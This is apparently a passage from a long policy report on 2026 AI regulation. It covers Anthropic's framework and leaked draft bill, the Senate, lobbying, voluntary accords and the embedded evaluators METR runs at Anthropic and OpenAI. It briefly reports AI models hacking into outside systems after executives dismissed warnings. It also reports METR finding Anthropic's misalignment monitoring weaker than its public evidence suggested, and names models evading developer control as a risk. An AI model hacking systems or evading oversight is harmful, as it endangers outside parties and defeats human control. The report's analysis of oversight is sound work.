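The company published a detailed framework with the essay. Anthropic would have to obey the rules itself. They would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes its main duties:

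- publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months;
- report serious security incidents within 15 days;
- hire an independent evaluator that has no financial ties to the developer;
- accept a system that rates and assigns evaluators, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one.

Under Anthropic's proposed framework, fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the framework. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the framework that it was more confident about some parts than others.

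Six-monthly reports would add little work for the company, because it already published similar ones. But if an official had the power to block a model, a single decision could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales and let a rival take the market. No other leading lab had asked for so much in such detail.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta in 2026

Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers belong to FINRA and pay for it, but it can fine or expel them. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Hassabis made the proposal in a personal essay, so it is stronger evidence of his own views than of Google's lobbying.

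How strict a FINRA-style body for AI would be depends on the laws and government supervision behind it. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. An AI version without such an agency would be weaker still. A lab that supports the idea may be asking for real supervision or for a way to avoid it, and praise on social media does not show which.

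According to *Politico*, Mark Zuckerberg thought even this went too far and told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. His position fits his public complaints about "doom" and Meta's opposition to SB 1047, but not the July statement that his chief scientist signed. Meta is the most consistent of the large developers, since Zuckerberg opposes much the same things in private that the company opposes in public.

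### The Senate bill of 29 September

On that Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, so the Senate held no vote and most senators never had to take a position.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security.

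Cruz argued that this gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws. He was working on a rival bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that morning that negotiations were stuck and might not produce any bill before the election.

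While the Senate declined to consider the bill, Amodei, Zuckerberg and other executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. The day ended with a voluntary safety accord. Earlier, when reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about legislation, he described a "statement of principles" on behalf of the industry and did not commit to any bill. Senator Brian Schatz, who supported Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for record share sales would really regulate themselves.

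Johnson's answer is direct evidence that politicians can use a voluntary promise as a reason to postpone a law, but it does not show that every executive at the lunch wanted that result. Amodei had called for binding rules in June and again two weeks before. Johnson had also opposed a moratorium well before the accord existed.

On 1 October, Warner promised to keep pushing the AI safety bill, but he expected Congress not to return until after the November election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Democrats then won both chambers. Federal AI legislation was still largely stalled on 30 November (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats would then have a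 majority in both chambers, but they might still need Republican votes in the Senate and would face a hostile president.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, *Politico* obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. A spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That was generous. The draft differed from the June framework on the points that mattered most:

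| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluators | A system to rate and assign them | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government may block one that poses unacceptable risk | The department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Stay in force unless federal rules are at least as strict | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 no longer apply |

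Officials could ask for a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which requires standards for evaluators, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

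Under the draft, a judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Calvin, who was "viscerally angry" about the bill, noticed that it did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it was under existing law.

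Hashim says the draft had good rules on company security and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, ways to deal with escaped models and automated research.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid, since the Commerce Department's restrictions on its models that summer ended through informal negotiation, without a hearing before a judge. Fear of arbitrary officials is a good reason to involve a court, but it doesn't explain why the court should consider only one side's harm or why California should lose its law.

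Another possible explanation is that Anthropic wrote what it thought could pass. Cruz had asked for independent judges and an end to the patchwork of state laws, and the draft provided for both. If so, the company gave up safeguards before anyone had offered anything in return.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promise four days after the leak. Amodei later said that he had not read the text, that some congressional offices had asked for it, and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account may well be accurate, and if so, the chief executive who writes most about regulation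 had not read the only document in which his company put its proposals into legal language.

### The five principles of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, returns to the stricter position of June and adds to it. Parekh summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
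2. The government or licensed third parties test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Every company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits for a set period before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

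The second principle reverses the October draft's reluctance to block models and extends the blocking power to training, which the public would otherwise not see. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter. By then the Democrats had won Congress and the draft had embarrassed Anthropic, and both may have contributed to the change. But the essay largely restates positions he held in June, when the politics were less favourable.

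On the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave 106 days in which each model could help build the next, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. Anthropic's own rule is therefore much weaker than the one it wants in law. It could argue that a longer wait would be ruinous unless its rivals also waited.

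Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers a long time because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have expected little harm from the delay or doubted that Congress would act, though one morning's price change is weak evidence of either.

Others reacted less warmly. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

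### Lobbying and campaign money

According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic quickly increased their spending, to roughly $3 million each in 2025. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so these totals do not measure effort on any one bill.

Much larger sums went to the 2026 elections through super PACs and similar groups, which can raise unlimited money for political advertising but are not allowed to coordinate it with candidates.

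| Group | Main donors from the AI industry | Amount announced or reported | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $125 million raised by the end of 2025 | One light national standard in place of state laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Safety rules, and no pre-emption without them |
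| Meta's own committees | Meta | $65 million planned for state races | Candidates friendly to the AI industry |

The amounts date from before the main campaign, so they understate what the groups spent by November. Even so, the groups opposed to strict state rules began with far more money than Anthropic gave to the other side.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. This was a warning to other state legislators that proposing a similar bill might hurt them politically. Brockman gave the group his own money, not OpenAI's. He and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC. It is reasonable to hesitate to attribute one executive's politics to a company, but the same caution then applies when an executive signs a petition.

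Anthropic's $20 million donation is harder to dismiss as talk than its essays. The sum is small for a company of its size, but it paid for campaigns against politicians its competitors supported. It also bought influence over the rules Anthropic would have to obey, which is what its critics fear.

### Developer against bill

A dash means that the company played no prominent part in its own name.

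| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Ten-year freeze | Federal rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Won amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed | Doubts about the strong version, welcomed the weak one | Opposed | Proposed mandatory tests, but drafted a weaker bill |
| OpenAI | Resisted the high-risk label | Opposed | Sought an alternative way to comply | Welcomed the weak version | Had asked for relief from state laws | Altman praised an industry regulator |
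| Google | Wanted duties placed on users of models | Opposed | – | – | Reportedly lobbied for it | Hassabis proposed an industry regulator |
| Meta | LeCun signed a letter against Parliament's version | Opposed | Friendly after it passed | – | Reportedly lobbied for it | Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a national regulator |
| xAI | – | Musk supported it | – | – | – | Musk praised an industry regulator |

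The record of Google, Meta and OpenAI mostly fits the view that developers protect their own position by resisting rules. It gives little support to the charge that large labs want heavy regulation to raise their rivals' costs. SB 1047 gave them a chance to support such regulation, since it applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, but all three companies opposed it.

Anthropic fits the more favourable view better than any other developer, because of the freeze and its donation. But it also preferred weaker versions of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and its October draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress. On the three state laws, it was most comfortable with duties close to what it already did. Only the proposals of June and November 2026 go well beyond that, and Anthropic's support for them is untested because no legislature has yet voted on them.

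The employees who backed SB 1047 against their companies' wishes are the best evidence for the third view, that concerned staff can ask for more than they would by signing a joint statement. They endorsed a specific bill with penalties and did not resign to do so.

Musk's conduct fits none of the three views. He supported a bill that would have bound his own company and that its competitors opposed, which looks sincere, but he signed nothing comparable afterwards, and xAI was missing from the July 2026 endorsements. OpenAI's conduct is almost as puzzling, since it asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but opposed a law without licences in 2024. The simplest explanation is that a company can like regulation in principle but dislike each specific rule once it would burden the company, without intending to deceive anyone.

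## Voluntary pledges and the outsiders who check them

While most of these bills stalled or passed in weaker form, developers made promises to governments instead. Most of the evidence that a company has broken such a promise is on its own computers, so usually the only outsiders who can check are the ones the company lets in.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised that both outsiders and their own staff would red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the commitments significant but open to many questions. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not settle who would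 audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the American commitments should still apply.

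Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders could not tell whether a zero meant poor security or good security that the company had never described.

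At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of companies agreed to set limits on the risks they would tolerate and to publish safety frameworks by the following February, a deadline some of them missed. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also committed them to being "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and not publishing its safety testing until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the word "appropriately" is too vague to settle the dispute.

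### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after the lunch at the White House, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

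webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which has four commitments:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
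2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that turning the four steps into law might make sense over time. The accord does not limit how fast they may develop AI, although Amodei had asked for such a limit two weeks earlier.

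The third commitment partly repeats one from 2023, when Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised external testing of their most powerful models. For them, the main changes were the wider scope of the checks and the board's role.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, found no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignores the accord therefore risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Anthropic had learned that summer that his anger is a real risk, but it depends more on his mood than on the accord's text. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they are so complex, but the third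 commitment depends on an outsider doing so.

Supporters and critics disagreed about whether the accord was a first step or a substitute for law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg also called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with other questions still open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought the risks could be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

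On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. OpenAI already had people whose job was to notice such problems. The second commitment could fail in the same way, because an internal team helps only if executives have to listen to it, and the accord lets each company decide how much power to give its own team.

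#### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Commitment | What each company should have done | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announced a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
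| Internal controls | Put minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Formed it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hired one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aimed to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Dates make the promises easier to check. Anyone can find out in January whether Meta has announced an auditor, whereas no outsider can tell whether its controls are "robust". But a company can meet all the deadlines with weak controls, a friendly auditor and one short meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they start a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so a company that sets lenient ones will pass more easily.

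Semafor reported the deadlines as binding, which seems too strong. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies signed ten principles in Britain. King Charles had invited developers and others to Dumfries House, in Scotland, two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles.

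The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether any of these principles are binding.

These promises are even harder to check than the White House's. An auditor can check whether a board committee has met, but to check these promises would first have to decide what makes a model prudent or dignified. The principles may still have some use as common knowledge, since rivals have now publicly accepted that humans should stay in control. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, went a little further at the signing, saying developers should not build a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity". A critic could hold Google to that statement more easily than to most of the principles, because companies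 already sell AI systems that work with less and less supervision.

### How embedded evaluation works

Amodei's September plan for embedded evaluators is the most serious attempt to let outsiders check whether developers keep their promises. The evaluators would verify that each company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic began this arrangement with six people from METR on 15 October.

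Anthropic itself chose METR as the evaluator. The company is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Anthropic provides the six evaluators with computers and desks.

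Six people from METR, a third-party evaluator, can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

**Publishing the findings.** Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but METR may tell readers that information was removed.

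Anthropic can withdraw the outside checkers' access, since no law requires it. A law of the kind Amodei wants would take that decision away from companies.

The last point matters because developers sometimes refuse. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), published two days before Amodei's essay. The institute is part of the British government and had worked with Anthropic before. If it can lose access to a new model, a nonprofit can too.

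#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
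|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Each publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Timing | No announced right to delay | OpenAI may ask for a delay |

Anthropic's terms are better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator with broad access can follow a clue from one system to another. An agreed scope could keep an evaluator away from the part of the company where the problem is. OpenAI's terms have the advantage of providing more than one opinion, so readers could see whether Apollo Research and METR disagreed about the same model.

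METR's presence at both companies may be the most useful feature of these arrangements. In the two-company game, each lab will slow down only if it expects to find out soon enough when the other cheats. METR could in principle confirm to each company that the other is keeping its promise, without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could weaken this check, because a report that arrives three months late may come after the company that cheated has built up a lead.

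Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors has a rival developer as a shareholder. Goodfire is therefore less likely to flatter OpenAI, but it is still not disinterested.

### Whether METR criticises Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR reviews parts of them. On 20 October, five days after the new arrangement became public, METR published its review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims different from people's.

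METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

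This last finding is a good reason to give evaluators access to more than the public report, because an outsider who had read only that report would have been too reassured.

METR had been critical before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a report from February 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had become too good for most of the company's tests of independent work to measure. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 of its own staff when it concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its junior researchers. Those 16 people knew the work, but they were also judging their employer's product.

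On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed the same pattern as the October review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

These criticisms are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, since an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would probably not have published them. They are weaker evidence that METR would oppose the company's plans, because in each case it accepted that the risk was low, and Anthropic could go on as before. Nobody knows yet how either would behave if METR concluded that a model due for release the following week was dangerous.

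#### An honest evaluator with weak instruments

METR's doubts about the methods matter as much as its independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is an 80% chance the risk is low. If it is low, an honest evaluator will say so 95% of the time. If it is high, the evaluator will sometimes miss this and report a low risk.

| Chance that the evaluator misses a high risk | Reader's belief that the risk is low, after a "low" report |
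|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 95% | 80% |

The reader learns nothing from the report in the last row, because the evaluator would write the same thing in either case. An honest evaluator who cannot measure the danger is no more reassuring than a corrupt one. Critics of METR have written mostly about its friendships and funding, and much less about this problem.

When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

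Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that "verifying" is the right word for what evaluators can do now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in going faster could join the debate. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one by seeing how each reached its conclusions.

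She calls the science of these risks "nascent" and sees that as a reason to disclose more now. Developers had used the same word to argue that legislation should wait.

By Cotra's standard, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did fairly well. METR explained its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research did much worse because Anthropic redacted it heavily. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason and arguably a safety reason too. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers have to trust METR most on how fast AI is improving itself, which is the question a pacing agreement would most need to settle.

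### Bank examiners or Arthur Andersen

Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. He thinks the evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron until a huge fraud destroyed both.

| | Bank examiners | Arthur Andersen at Enron | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The government | Enron | Anthropic |
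| Who paid | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | Enron, $52 million in 2000 | METR's donors, though Anthropic gives free use of its models |
| Did the law require them? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What they publish | Very little about individual banks | An opinion on the accounts | Full reports, with redactions |
| What they can do about a problem | Order changes and seek fines | Refuse to approve the accounts | Tell the public |
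| Could the company get rid of them? | No | Yes | Yes |

METR lacks a bank examiner's legal powers, as Karpf and Gyges both stress. But legal power has not always been enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had seen some of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The public knew almost nothing of this because American law keeps such findings confidential. METR, by contrast, can warn the public but cannot force anyone to act.

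Enron is an awkward example for Karpf's claim that monitoring fails without government enforcement, since the law required Enron to have an audit. Andersen's independence suffered because Enron chose and paid it, and more than half of the fees were for consulting and other services. Andersen could lose all that business if it refused to approve the accounts. METR takes no fees, so it has much less to lose in that way, though being shut out by Anthropic would badly damage its research.

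Karpf could answer that the government required audits without properly supervising the auditors, since accountants largely regulated themselves. Congress changed that in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect audit firms and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Nobody inspects AI evaluators, and the accord of 29 September sets no standard for an "independent external auditor". A signatory could therefore hire a firm that gets most of its income from that signatory and still meet the December deadline.

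Publicity alone may do more to enforce a pacing agreement than Karpf allows. If Anthropic removed METR during one, its rivals would notice at once and could start racing again. That threat might deter Anthropic even without a regulator. It would not help with dangers that rivals have no reason to punish, such as a flaw they all share.

### Pay, friendship and later jobs

Karpf also makes an argument that does not depend on the law. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills and data, and a desk in the same building, might earn a fifth of that and would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If a donor matched the salaries, he expects the money would come from people invested in the company. Either way, he thinks evaluators will be outmatched or join the firms they examine.

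An outside evaluator who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason to avoid criticizing it. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR suggests that some people will give up a job at a developer, but a sound arrangement shouldn't depend on unusual people. Banking and accounting have a partial remedy. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar rule for auditors who take top financial jobs at a client. METR could adopt such a rule without legislation, though this might make recruiting harder.

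Gyges argues more broadly that METR is not independent. Under accountants' standards, Gyges says, METR would probably have to withdraw, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. The free use of models is also worth a lot of money, since it is the main thing the labs sell.

The funding argument is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It supported the research centre that METR split off from, and funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where RAND's money would go, but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion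 is right, Anthropic could not cut off the grant. The ties are a good reason to want a second evaluator without them, but only a weak reason to disbelieve a particular finding.

The objection that there are too few outside evaluators is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees. Six evaluators at Anthropic would be roughly one for every 900 people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn in July. Six people could look into a few important questions but could not monitor the whole company.

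METR has conceded part of this. In an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank regulators. The note reads like such a correction, but METR wrote it before it had desks at Anthropic.

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. Its use of several evaluators partly addresses the complaint about METR's social circle, since Accenture's consultants are less likely to share a research centre with lab staff. But Accenture advises companies on using AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

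## Developers on government and international advisory bodies

METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas governments invite executives onto advisory bodies to advise on rules that their own companies may have to obey. Officials can ignore the advice, but a seat lets a company learn early what they are planning and try to change their minds.

### Who has held the seats

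Congress set up the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president, and its first 27 members joined in 2022. They included Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, who became the committee's vice-chair. Manyika later co-chaired the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the secretary-general appointed in October 2023 to propose international arrangements for governing AI. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was another of its 39 members.

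The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as pipelines and power grids. The department's announcement, reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), lists 22 members, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Sundar Pichai.

President Trump has two main sources of organised advice on AI. Business leaders hold almost all the seats on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), while the leaders of his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, are all government officials.

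| Body and date of the list | People | From frontier developers | Share | Share if Microsoft and Amazon count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee, April 2022 | 27 | 2 | 7% | 15% |
| UN High-level Advisory Body, October 2023 | 39 | 2 | 5% | 8% |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 | 22 | 3 | 14% | 23% |
| PCAST, March 2026 | 13 | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | 6 named officials | 0 | 0% | 0% |

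These shares are smaller than people worried about industry capture might expect, but they exclude investors. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, sat on the UN body, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, sits on PCAST. Counting them as developers raises the developers' share to 8% of the UN body and 23% of PCAST.

The shares also exclude companies that don't develop AI. Corporate leaders held 13 of the 22 seats on the Homeland Security board, including the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Their interests can differ from an AI developer's, since an airline that buys an AI system would probably want the developer to pay when the system fails. The board's list gives Fei-Fei Li's affiliation as Stanford, although she started an AI company, World Labs, that year.

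### Whom a member speaks for

Under American law, an outside adviser to the government can serve as a special government employee or as a representative. Special government employees are temporary officials who must give independent judgement, disclose their financial interests and generally stay out of matters that would affect those interests. Representatives speak for a company or another group and are not expected to be impartial.

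The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) provided for "Representative Members only" and excluded special government employees. Altman could therefore argue for OpenAI's interests without disclosing his own. The arrangement is at least candid, because no one reading the membership list could mistake him for a neutral expert.

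However, the department also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory groups to meet in public and open their records, citing the sensitivity of the subject. The act already lets agencies close individual meetings that should not be public, such as a discussion of how to attack a power grid. Because of the exemption, the public did not know what any member had asked for, only whom each one represented.

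Members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body served in a personal capacity. Murati was supposed to give her own opinion, not OpenAI's, though she was helping to run the company at the time. The UN has since set stricter rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members also serve "in their personal capacity", but must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an affiliation, which limits any company to 5% of the seats. The panel summarises evidence and may not tell governments what to do, so members have less to gain by biasing its findings.

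The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, gives developers a smaller role. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the first full edition, in January 2025, stated that its independent experts had "full discretion over its content". Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts. The writers could accept a correction from a company reviewer who had seen an unreleased model and reject a request to soften a conclusion. The report is still not free of interests, since Bengio is a prominent campaigner for caution.

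The EU's AI Act has the strictest rule. Members of its scientific panel, up to 60 experts who advise on the most capable models, must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". This covers far more companies than the frontier developers, so it would probably exclude the founders of small AI firms too. Companies, civil society groups and universities can apply to join a separate advisory forum.

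Besides advising, the European panel can send the European Commission a formal alert if its members suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and test the model. These powers weaken the usual argument for giving developers seats, that outsiders don't know enough, because a regulator that can demand information depends less on executives' willingness to share it.

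#### Members who attend but do not answer

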